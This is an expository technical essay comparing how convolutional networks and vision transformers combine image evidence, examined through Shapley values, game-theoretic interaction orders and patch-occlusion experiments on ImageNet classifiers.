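# How convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in the structure of the evidence their predictions rely on

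## Convolutional networks, vision transformers and the evidence for a prediction

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, stacks of layers whose weights come from training on labelled examples. The two dominant families are convolutional networks, which led the field through the 2010s, and vision transformers, which became competitive in 2020. They use different operations to combine information from different parts of a picture. These different operations don't necessarily mean that their predictions rely on differently structured evidence, and a small body of work, mostly from 2022 to 2025, has tried to measure whether they do.

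A network might give the right class a probability of 95% for a photograph of an indigo bird, based on only three regions of the picture, the head, the wing and the tail. It may add them up, so that each region raises the confidence by its own amount regardless of what else is visible. Any one region may instead be enough, with the others adding nothing. Or the network may need all three, so that it fails to recognise the bird if a branch covers the tail. These networks give the same answer on the full photograph and differ only when something covers part of the bird.

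Trained networks mix these behaviours. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) describes two tendencies in how networks respond to patches, which are square blocks of pixels that an experimenter shows or hides as one unit. A compositional network loses confidence gradually as patches are removed from a set that was enough for a confident prediction, which is close to adding. A disjunctive network is confident when it sees all the patches in any one of several small sets. Jiang and colleagues also warn that any network behaves in each of these ways on some images, and that the differences show up only in averages, in their case over 5,000 images.

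Do convolutional networks such as ResNet differ on average from transformers such as Swin and DeiT in how far they add evidence, accept alternatives or require combinations? If they do, is the difference due to attention or to something else introduced with it?

### Convolution and self-attention

Inside a convolutional network a picture is a grid of positions with a list of numbers, a feature vector, at each. A convolutional layer computes the new vector at position $p$ from the old vectors in a small square around it:

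$$y_p = \sum_{\delta} W_\delta \, x_{p+\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the square, typically 3×3, and the weights $W_\delta$ are the same at every position, so when the bird moves across the picture, the response moves with it. Combining information from a head and a tail that lie far apart takes several such layers, because the receptive field (the region of the picture that can influence a given unit) starts small and widens with depth. It is 3 positions wide after one 3×3 layer, 5 after two and $2n+1$ after $n$, and it grows faster where the network also shrinks the grid.

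A vision transformer begins by cutting the picture into square blocks and turning each into a vector. The papers call these blocks both patches and tokens. Token is the less confusing word, since the experimenter's patches need not match them: Jiang and colleagues hide squares of a 7×7 grid whichever network they test. In a self-attention layer, each token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all by learned linear maps, and its new vector is

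$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and the softmax turns the products into positive weights that sum to 1. If $j$ runs over the whole picture, head and tail can meet in the very first layer. There is a further difference from convolution, which is easy to miss. The weight that a convolution gives to "two steps to the left" is fixed once training ends, whereas $a_{ij}$ depends on what tokens $i$ and $j$ contain.

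Neither operation determines how the evidence combines. Let $h$ be 1 if the head is visible and 0 otherwise, and define $w$ the same way for the wing. ResNet applies a function called ReLU after its convolutions, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+w-1)$ is 1 only when both parts are visible, $h+w-\mathrm{ReLU}(h+w-1)$ is 1 when at least one is, and $h+w$ adds the evidence from the two parts. Transformers have a similar nonlinear function in the small network that follows each attention layer, so both families can implement all three kinds of bird recogniser. They may still differ in inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

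The biases are known to differ in some respect. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) and pointed out that a convolutional network has locality built into every layer, while ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When they trained ViT on about 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether the bias also favours sums, alternatives or combinations.

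### ResNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built ResNet mostly from 3×3 convolutions with shortcut connections. Each block of two or three layers takes an input $x$, computes $F(x)$ and outputs $F(x)+x$. The block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, turns a 224-pixel-wide picture into a 56×56 grid of vectors, then shrinks the grid in stages to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. It averages the 49 vectors in the final grid, and one linear layer converts the average into class outputs.

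The last step is thus a sum over places, but the 49 vectors that ResNet adds up need not represent local cues. With the layer sizes that He and colleagues list, the receptive field in the last stage is about twice as wide as the picture, so each vector may already encode some combination of head, wing and tail.

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but changes the training so that 1.3 million images are enough. DeiT divides the picture into a 14×14 grid of tokens, each 16 pixels wide, and keeps that grid through all 12 layers, with attention over the whole picture in each. It adds a "class token" to these 196 tokens and makes its prediction from that token alone, so information from the picture has to reach the class token through attention. The small version, DeiT-S,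 has 22 million weights and is usually compared with ResNet-50, while DeiT-Ti has 5 million and is compared with ResNet-18.

Some versions of DeiT also learn by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network. Touvron and colleagues found that a convolutional network is a better teacher than a transformer, even when the convolutional network is less accurate. A convolutional teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, while a DeiT teacher with 81.8% produced a student with only 81.9%. The researchers think the student probably inherits the teacher's inductive bias. If so, a distilled DeiT has the architecture of a transformer but has learned partly to behave like a convolutional network, so it doesn't represent either family well.

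Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), restricts attention to windows of 7×7 tokens. Its tokens start out 4 pixels wide, so a window in the first stage spans 28 pixels. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that tokens on either side of a window's edge can exchange information. Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of tokens into one, which gives it the same sequence of grids as ResNet: 56, 28, 14 and 7 on a side. One window covers the whole picture only in the last stage, where the grid is itself 7×7. The windows are meant to reduce computation. The computation needed to compare tokens with each other grows with the square of the number of tokens under global attention but only linearly under windows, which is a 64-fold saving for the 56×56 grid.

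To build ConvNeXt, Liu, Mao and colleagues (*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, 2022) started with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and made it more like Swin step by step, without adding attention. They replaced the first layers with one that splits the image into 4×4-pixel blocks, mixed information across positions separately from information across features, widened the 3×3 kernels to 7×7, removed most of the nonlinear functions and replaced the normalisation method. ConvNeXt reached 82.0% accuracy on the standard benchmark, against 81.3% for Swin-T, a small version of Swin of about the same size.

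| Network | How it mixes places | Span of one mixing layer, first stage | Span, last stage | Grid (positions per side) | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3×3 convolution | 12 pixels | 96 pixels | 56, 28, 14, 7 | batch |
| DeiT-S | attention over all tokens | whole picture | whole picture | 14 throughout | layer |
| Swin-T | attention in shifted 7×7 windows | 28 pixels | whole picture | 56, 28, 14, 7 | layer |
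| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7 convolution | 28 pixels | up to the whole picture | 56, 28, 14, 7 | layer |

The spans in the table are calculated from the published sizes for an image 224 pixels wide. Swin matches ConvNeXt rather than DeiT in its first-stage span and its sequence of grids, and all three use layer normalisation. The contrast between convolutional networks and transformers therefore combines differences in the operation, its reach, the hierarchy of grids and the normalisation. A study that compares one ResNet with one Swin varies several of these at once.

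Comparing a convolutional network with a vision transformer usually means comparing different training methods as well. "A ConvNet for the 2020s", which introduced ConvNeXt, first retrained an unmodified ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a different optimiser and much heavier alteration of the training images. That alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, a little over half of the distance to Swin-T. Some of the alterations are directly relevant to the bird behind the branch, because they hide parts of objects. Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle of the training image, and CutMix covers part of it with a piece of another image. A network trained this way has processed partly hidden objects many times, which may not be true of an older ResNet.

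The normalisation column matters because Jiang and colleagues found that normalisation affects the use of evidence more than the choice between convolution and attention does. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from the features, divides by a standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps training stable. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature separately, across all positions and all the images processed together in training. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced layer normalisation, which computes them across the features of a single example and so works the same way in training and in use.

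### Clean, adversarial and corrupted images

Nearly all of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. A clean image is one of these photographs, unaltered, and networks still misclassify some clean images.

An adversarial image is a photograph with a perturbation, almost invisible to people, computed to make a network fail. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, used the iterative fast gradient sign method. It finds the direction of change in each pixel that increases the network's error, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, and repeats, keeping each pixel within a limit $\epsilon$ of its original value. They set the limit at 16 of the 255 brightness levels, although a limit of 4 was enough to fool ResNet-18 and Swin-T every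 time on 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly.

Corrupted images are degraded by effects such as fog, noise or a change of brightness, which are not designed to fool a particular network. The usual source is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying such corruptions to ImageNet photographs at increasing levels of severity. Corrupted images should be distinguished from adversarial ones because protection against one kind of damage does not carry over to the other. Sumiyasu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks made robust to adversarial perturbations did worse under fog than ordinary networks.

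### Why a heat map cannot tell the three ways apart

Comparing networks requires a score for how strongly a picture, or part of one, supports the true class. Sumiyasu and colleagues use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives that class. The score is 0 at 50%, about 3 at 95% and about −3 at 5%, and unlike the probability it does not flatten out near certainty.

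Suppose the bird picture scores −3 with all three regions hidden and 3 with all of them visible. The three imaginary networks give the following scores when one or two regions are visible.

| Regions visible | Adds them up | Accepts any one | Requires all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| one | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| two | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The most common way to explain a prediction is a heat map, which assigns one importance value to each patch and colours the picture accordingly. A principled way to get such values is the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the patches as players who share out a reward. For patch $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ patches, with $f(S)$ the score when only the patches in $S$ are visible, it is

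$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

The formula averages the change in score when patch $i$ is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the patches one at a time. In the adding network, the head adds 2 in every order. In the network that accepts any one region, the head adds 6 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its average is 2. In the network that requires all three regions, the head adds 6 only when it comes last, which also happens in a third of the orders, so its average is again 2. The same calculation gives 2 for the wing and the tail. All three networks therefore get the same heat map, although the second keeps its full score when any two regions are removed and the third loses its full score when any one is removed.

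One might reply that this is a quirk of averaging, and that it would be better to hide each region in turn and record the drop. On the full picture the drops are 2, 0 and 6 for the three networks, which does separate them. But consider a fourth network that scores −3, 1, 1 and 3 as regions appear: any one region is worth 4 points, and the complete set is worth 2 more. Hiding a single region costs it 2 points, exactly as in the adding network. The two differ only when two regions are hidden together, and a map with one value per patch has no place to record that. (Many real heat maps have cruder problems, too. Jiang and colleagues cite tests in which most gradient-based maps behaved like edge detectors and hardly depended on the network's predictions.)

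The choice of output also matters. Expressed as probabilities, the adding network's successive outputs are 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%, so the second region appears to add about twice as much as the first, and the network no longer seems to be adding. Sumiyasu and colleagues use log-odds, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the ratio of the probability on the partial picture to the probability on the full one, so a finding on one scale may not hold on the other.

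Scoring an image with every combination of patches visible would show what evidence the prediction relies on. A 7×7 grid has $2^{49}$ combinations, more than 500 trillion, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Some sample pairs of patches and measure their interaction by comparing their joint effect on the score with their separate effects. Others search for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full-image confidence and have no smaller subset that does.

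## What the order of an interaction measures

An interaction compares what two patches do together with what they do separately. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible (the Shapley formula above called it $f(S)$). For two patches $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of other patches that stay visible throughout, the interaction is

$$D(i,j,S) = \bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) + v(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) + v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

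The set $S$ is the context. Computing this number takes four runs of the network, usually with filler in place of the hidden patches, and the choice of filler can change the result.

Let $i$ be the bird's head and $j$ its wing. $D$ is also the amount the head adds when the wing is visible, $v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})$, minus the amount it adds when the wing is hidden, $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$. In the imaginary network that accepts any one region, with the tail hidden, the head adds 6 points if the wing is hidden and nothing if it is visible, so $D$ is −6. With the tail visible, $D$ is 0 because the tail alone already earns all 6 points. For the network that requires all three regions, $D$ is 0 with the tail hidden and 6 with it visible. For the adding network, it is 0 in both cases. The fourth network gives 4 points for any one region and 2 more for the complete set, so $D$ is −4 with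 the tail hidden and 2 with it visible. Measuring the pair in both contexts therefore distinguishes all four networks, which neither kind of heat map could do.

An interaction can be negative because two patches are redundant or because they conflict, and $D$ alone isn't enough to tell which. In the −6 case, the head and wing both support the right class, and the second one is merely redundant. A real conflict, such as the head of one species next to the wing of another, can also make $D$ negative.

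### From the Shapley value to orders

In 1999 the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens extended the Shapley value from single players to groups. For a pair $(i,j)$, their interaction index is the Shapley value of $i$ with $j$ always visible, minus the Shapley value of $i$ with $j$ always hidden. This equals a weighted average of $D(i,j,S)$ over every possible context $S$, with the same total weight given to each context size.

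Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, split this average by the size of the context. (Dropout is a training method that switches off random units of a network, and they wanted to know what it does to interactions.) With $n$ patches in the picture,

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \underset{|S|=m}{\mathrm{mean}}\; D(i,j,S), \qquad I(i,j) = \frac{I^{(0)}(i,j) + I^{(1)}(i,j) + \dots + I^{(n-2)}(i,j)}{n-1}$$

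The number $m$ is the order. At order 0, only the two patches are ever visible, and at order $n-2$, the rest of the picture is visible too.

A picture cut into 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, so researchers average over pairs as well, and they do it in two ways. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, keep the signs and average $I^{(m)}$ itself over pairs and images. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, discard the signs and compute an interaction strength:

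$$J^{(m)} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x,i,j}\,\bigl|I^{(m)}(i,j\mid x)\bigr|}{\mathrm{mean}_{m'}\,\mathrm{mean}_{x,i,j}\,\bigl|I^{(m')}(i,j\mid x)\bigr|}$$

where $x$ runs over the images. The denominator sets the average strength over all orders to 1, so that networks with very different scores fit on one graph. It also makes the profile relative: if a network's strength goes up at low orders, it has to come down somewhere else, even if nothing changed there.

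The absolute value comes after the average over contexts, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose an image has four patches, and patches 1 and 2 together raise the score by 1 when only patch 3 is also visible, lower it by 1 when only patch 4 is, and have no joint effect when both or neither are. The two contexts at order 1 cancel, so the pair has an interaction of zero at every order, although its joint effect is large in half of the contexts. The first and last orders have only one possible context each, but with 256 patches the middle order has more than $10^{75}$. Effects can cancel far more at the middle order, so a low strength there doesn't show that pairs rarely interact in such contexts.

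Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) measure this cancellation in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*. They divide the strength of the interaction after averaging over contexts by the average size of the interactions in individual contexts. The ratio is 1 if a pair always acts in the same direction and close to 0 if its effects cancel. In ResNets with ordinary 3×3 kernels, the ratio was lower at middle orders than at low ones, so cancellation between contexts explains some of the weakness at middle orders.

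### Five functions of four patches

The small functions below illustrate what each order measures. In the first four, the score depends only on how many of the four patches are visible, so every pair of patches has the same interaction value in every context of a given size.

| Function | Score with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 patches visible | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the patches | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
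| Any one patch | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three patches | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All four patches | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, one other patch is visible at order 1. Adding $i$ or $j$ alone makes two patches, which isn't enough, and adding both makes three, so $D = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. At order 2, two others are visible. Either $i$ or $j$ now completes the three and the other is a spare, so $D = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The average over the three orders is 0, the same as for a plain sum. The index of Grabisch and Roubens is therefore the same for both functions, even though their values at individual orders differ.

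Now let the score be 1 whenever patches 1 and 2 are both visible, whether or not patches 3 and 4 are. For this pair $D = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in every context, so its interaction is 1 at orders 0, 1 and 2. All the other pairs get 0. At order 2, this pair has the same interaction as a pair in the function that needs all four patches. Similarly, in a picture of 256 patches, a combination of just two would have an interaction of 1 at order 254. A high-order value means that two patches interact when nearly all the others are visible, not that their interaction depends on the others being visible.

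At the last order, where $S$ is the rest of the picture, $D$ equals the loss from hiding $i$, plus the loss from hiding $j$, minus the loss from hiding both. If both patches are essential, all three losses are equal and $D$ is positive. If either patch can substitute for the other, hiding one causes no loss but hiding both does, so $D$ is negative. Cheng and colleagues similarly observe that high-order interactions involve a lot of context but can also be regarded as simple, since they measure how the absence of a few pixels damages the whole.

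### Group effects

The fifth function calls for a measure that goes by the patches needed rather than by the patches in view. Game theory has one, the Harsanyi dividend, or group effect. The group effect of a set $T$ is what remains of its score after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives it as an alternating sum, here with the total it implies:

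$$H(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} H(T)$$

The second equation means that any score is the sum of the effects of all the groups that are completely visible, counting the score of the blank picture as the effect of the empty group. If a function equals $c$ when every patch of $T$ is visible and 0 otherwise, then $T$ has a group effect of $c$ and every other group has an effect of 0. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists this property among the axioms of the measure. In the fifth function, only the group made up of patches 1 and 2 has a nonzero effect.

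The link to orders takes two steps. Write each of the four scores in $D(i,j,S)$ as a sum of group effects. Every group that lacks $i$ or $j$ cancels, which leaves

$$D(i,j,S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} H(T\cup\{i,j\})$$

Then average over all contexts of size $m$. A particular set $T$ of $t$ further patches lies inside a random context of size $m$ with probability $\binom{m}{t}/\binom{n-2}{t}$, so

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{t}}{\binom{n-2}{t}} \sum_{|T|=t} H(T\cup\{i,j\})$$

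For $t=0$ the weight is 1 at every order, so the fifth function has a flat profile. With 256 patches, a group of the pair plus two more patches has a weight of 0.2% at order 13, 25% at order 127 and 90% at order 241. A group of the pair plus twenty more has a weight below one in a million at order 127 and about a third at order 241. Large groups therefore contribute almost only at high orders, but small groups also contribute there, with greater weight. Low orders are more selective, because order $m$ contains no group of more than $m+2$ patches.

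Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) recognised this in *Technical Note*, where they describe order $m$ as a "mixture" and define a purified version that counts only groups of exactly $m+2$ patches. (The binomial coefficient in their last formula is upside down; the dropout study gives it correctly.) The later image studies by the same research group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, still use the mixed version.

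One obstacle to using group effects directly is the number of groups to compute. An image of 256 patches has $2^{256}$ of them. Deng and colleagues calculated every group effect for small networks that classify table rows of 10 or 12 entries, which have 1,024 or 4,096 groups, and found that most of the effects were close to zero.

Group effects aren't always easier to interpret either. For the function that returns 1 if any of four patches is present, the group effects are 1 for every single patch, −1 for every pair, 1 for every set of three and −1 for all four. The last value corrects for alternatives that the smaller groups have counted more than once, and doesn't mean that the function needs all four patches. The orders describe this function more simply, with −1 at order 0 and 0 at every higher order. The reverse can be true of a function that needs a combination of patches, which has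 simple group effects but may spread over many orders.

### The curve behind the signed average

If the signs are kept and the average runs over all pairs, the interactions reduce to something much more familiar. Let $V(k)$ be the mean score over all sets of $k$ visible patches. Pick a random pair and a random context of size $m$. The context is then a random set of $m$ patches, the context with one of the pair is a random set of $m+1$, and the context with both is a random set of $m+2$. Averaging the four terms of $D$ gives

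$$\bar I^{(m)} = V(m+2) - 2V(m+1) + V(m)$$

This is the second difference of the curve of mean score against number of visible patches, which measures how sharply the curve bends at that point. The result also follows from a property that Ren and colleagues prove in their supplement, that a patch's average interaction at order $m$ equals the average amount it adds in contexts of size $m+1$ minus the average amount it adds in contexts of size $m$.

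Adding up the bends gives the change in slope from one end of the curve to the other, so the average over all orders is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\bar I^{(m)} = \frac{\bigl(V(n)-V(n-1)\bigr) - \bigl(V(1)-V(0)\bigr)}{n-1}$$

The average depends only on how much the first patch adds to a blank picture and how much the last patch adds to a nearly complete one. If the output is 1 when at least three patches are present and 0 otherwise, both amounts are 0, so the average is 0 even though the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the third patch.

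Because of these identities, a signed profile can be drawn from mean scores alone, recorded while hiding random patches, so it contains no information about which patches work together. For example, the fifth function depends entirely on patches 1 and 2, while a function that awards 1/6 of a point for each of the six pairs that is completely visible treats all patches alike. Both have the curve 0, 0, 1/6, 1/2, 1 and an average interaction of 1/6 at every order. The unsigned strength doesn't distinguish them either, because one pair with an interaction of 1 and five with 0 have the same average as six pairs with 1/6 each.

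Interactions also depend on the choice of output. The adding network for the bird has no interactions in log-odds, the output Deng and colleagues use. In probabilities, it has an interaction of 0.24 at order 0 and −0.24 at order 1. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, which gives −0.74 at both orders. A network that only adds up its evidence could therefore appear to have redundancy in Ren and colleagues' study but not in Deng and colleagues'.

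### How much each order contributes to the score

The full score is the sum of a blank-picture score, what each patch adds on its own, and all the interactions:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i}\bigl(v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\,I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all patches, and the sum over $i\neq j$ counts each pair twice, once in each direction. Ren and colleagues prove this formula too. The weight falls as the order rises because, when patches are revealed one at a time, an early bend in the curve changes the slope for every later step, while the last bend affects only one step. Order $m$ has $n-1-m$ steps after it, and dividing that number by the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs gives the weight.

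The function that accepts any one patch provides a check. Each of its four patches adds 1 on its own, which gives 4. Each of the twelve ordered pairs has an interaction of −1 at order 0, with a weight of 3/12, so together the pairs add −3. The total is 1, as it should be.

With 256 patches, order 0 has 255 times the weight of order 254. The 26 lowest orders together have 19% of the total weight, and the 26 highest have about 1%. The strength that Deng and colleagues plot leaves out these weights, so low and high orders with equal strength do not necessarily contribute equally to the prediction. The high orders could be several times stronger and still contribute less. Multiplying the strengths by the weights would not correct this, because positive and negative interactions offset each other in the score, but the strength is calculated without their signs.

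The single-patch terms can matter as well. Ren and colleagues drop these terms when they apply the formula to adversarial images, because they reason that a single pixel usually has little importance. That is reasonable for pixels but less safe for larger patches, particularly if any one of several patches is enough to make the network confident. In the example above, the single patches contribute 4 to a final score of 1.

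### Order, distance and the content of the image

The definition of order doesn't depend on where the two patches are, so two patches in opposite corners can interact strongly at order 0, and two adjacent patches can do so at order 254. Even a small context can span the image, since thirteen patches drawn at random from 256 are scattered across it. A low-order interaction may therefore involve evidence from anywhere in the image. Distance matters only when researchers choose the pairs by position, as Zhang and colleagues did in the dropout study when they mapped how strongly each cell of a 16×16 grid interacts with its neighbours.

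Even so, researchers commonly treat low order as local detail and high order as global shape. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain this reading at greatest length in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They illustrate it with a pair of patches on a bird's head, with 2, 10 and then 20 other patches visible. The head is still recognisable with little context, so they conclude that low-order interactions encode local cues that don't depend on context. When most of the bird is visible, its body and surroundings identify the head, so they associate high orders with long-range relations.

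The pair stays on the head throughout this example, so the example can't show anything about distance within the pair. The claim about independence from context also has a problem, because the fifth function is completely independent of context, yet its interaction is exactly as strong at high orders as at low ones. Deng and colleagues stress that different orders describe the same pair in different surroundings, not different pairs. That reading seems right to me, and it doesn't support describing the orders as "local" and "global".

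Cheng and colleagues offer experimental evidence from ResNets, with each image cut into a 32×32 grid. Their most direct test uses two datasets made with pasted bird heads. In the first, the network had to tell images with a complete head from images with only part of one, so recognising a beak or an eye was not enough. In the second, it had to tell images with a head from images without one, so any recognisable part would do. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 several times on each dataset from different starting weights. The networks that needed the complete head had relatively more of their interaction strength at high orders, and the results varied little between runs.

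This is good evidence that a task which requires many patches jointly shifts interaction strength towards high orders, as the formula for group effects predicts. The reverse inference is much weaker. A network with strong high-order interactions may be using a whole shape, or it may be using pairs or small groups of patches that keep working when the rest of the picture is visible. The term "global" is also too broad for a head pasted into a scene, since the head covers only part of the image.

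Other results from Cheng and colleagues show that high-order interactions can reflect much besides shape. They sorted ImageNet photographs by the strength of a ResNet-50's interactions with 90% of the picture as context. Hourglasses and irons, which have rigid and fairly uniform outlines, ranked high. So did the red-breasted merganser, a duck, because the network relied on the duck together with the water around it. Stone walls and fields of rape blossom ranked low, but so did mountain bikes and rocking chairs, which people would recognise by their shape. Cheng and colleagues accordingly describe both textures and shapes as either global or local, so even on their account order doesn't correspond to the distinction between texture and shape.

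In another experiment, some slightly noisy training images had random labels, so a ResNet-18 could only get them right by memorising them. Interactions above 80% of the maximum order helped the network more on these images than on normal ones. Strong high-order interactions may therefore be a sign of memorisation rather than of recognising the object as a whole.

The main evidence about low-order interactions is a set of heat maps of the contexts in which selected pairs interacted strongly. These maps highlighted edges, colours and small areas of texture. They are examples, so they don't establish how often low-order interactions are local across images and pairs. Ren and colleagues later cited this work as having proven the link between order and type of feature, but a handful of image experiments on one family of networks don't prove that link.

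In 2021, and again in 2025, Deng and colleagues trained versions of two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, with an extra penalty that suppressed either low-order or high-order interactions. They then hid image patches either at random or only around the border, leaving the centre intact. The versions with mostly high-order interactions lost much more accuracy from random hiding than from border hiding, and Deng and colleagues take this gap as a measure of reliance on global structure. But border hiding also preserves more of the object, since objects tend to be near the centre. The penalty that suppresses low-order interactions also trains the network to give uninformative outputs on randomly masked images, which partly explains its poor accuracy on them.

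None of these tests of meaning included a transformer. Cheng and colleagues varied the architecture within the ResNet family by changing the kernels to 2×2, 7×7 or 11×11. Larger kernels and wider layers both tended to produce weaker interactions that were more consistent across contexts. Swin's layers also have a wider span than ResNet's, so that span could cause a difference between their interaction profiles even if attention itself had no effect.

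## What a network sees when patches are hidden

Interactions and minimal sufficient explanations both depend on scores for pictures in which only some patches are visible. A convolutional network can't leave a region out, so researchers have to fill it with something, and the network responds to that filler as well as to the visible patches. Measuring an interaction of order 12 in a picture of 256 patches takes four runs, each with 12 to 14 visible patches and at least 242 filled ones.

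### What goes in place of a patch

| Replacement | What it adds to the image |
|---|---|
| Black | dark squares with sharp edges |
| Mean colour of the dataset | grey squares with sharp edges, usually of lower contrast |
| Random colour or noise | edges and, with noise, a fine texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blurred copy of the picture | few edges, but a faint version of the hidden content |
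| Nothing (the token is dropped) | no new content, but fewer tokens for attention to combine |

Setting pixels to zero makes them black if it is done before preprocessing, but grey if it is done after, because standard preprocessing subtracts the mean colour from every image. Deng and colleagues describe the mean as the typical choice for computing interactions. Jiang and colleagues mainly used blur, and note that grey squares can add edges that distort predictions.

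Setting hidden pixels to zero can still affect what a convolutional network computes. A zero pixel contributes nothing to the first weighted sum, but later steps add learned offsets, and where zeros meet visible pixels the kernel responds to a boundary that is not in the photograph. Blurring the hidden patches avoids most of these boundaries but preserves some of their information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred entire ImageNet pictures and could still roughly tell the labels by eye. A fully blurred picture used as the "blank" therefore contains some evidence from every patch.

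A plain vision transformer such as ViT or DeiT allows another method, which Jain and colleagues call dropping tokens. The network first turns the complete picture into tokens, each with an encoding of its position. The experimenter then deletes the tokens for the hidden region, and attention runs over the set $S$ of those that remain:

$$y_i = \sum_{j\in S} a_{ij}v_j, \qquad \sum_{j\in S} a_{ij} = 1$$

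Dropping the tokens of hidden patches keeps black or grey squares out of the calculation, but the remaining attention weights grow because they have to sum to 1. If a token gave weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the head, the wing and the background, deleting the background would raise the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. A convolution can't drop patches because it needs a value at every position under its kernel. Swin can't do so without modification either, because it merges tokens in complete 2×2 groups, so a comparison of Swin with ResNet normally needs filler for both.

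### Accuracy with half the image missing

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and set a random share of them to zero. With half the patches hidden, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, which has about as many weights, fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% of the images correctly even with 90% of the patches hidden. Three versions of Swin also did better than ResNet-50. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional family, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but clearly worse than the smallest DeiT.

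This collapse has two possible explanations. ResNet-50 might need many patches jointly, so that a random half of the picture rarely contains enough of them, or it might be able to recognise a half-hidden object if the black squares didn't disrupt its prediction. Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues favours the second explanation. They shrank each complete picture to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas. ResNet-50 averaged only 5.4% accuracy, against 62.9% for DeiT-S, even though no part of the object was missing. Shrinking also changes the size of the object, so the black area may not account for the whole loss.

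They also set random features to zero inside ResNet-50. Removing 25% of the features that enter its first main stage reduced accuracy to 0.14%, whereas removing 75% of those just before the final average left it at 73.6%. Zeros therefore do most of their damage in the early layers. (Each vector in the final grid can already draw on the whole picture, so this doesn't mean that ResNet-50 can manage with a quarter of the patches.)

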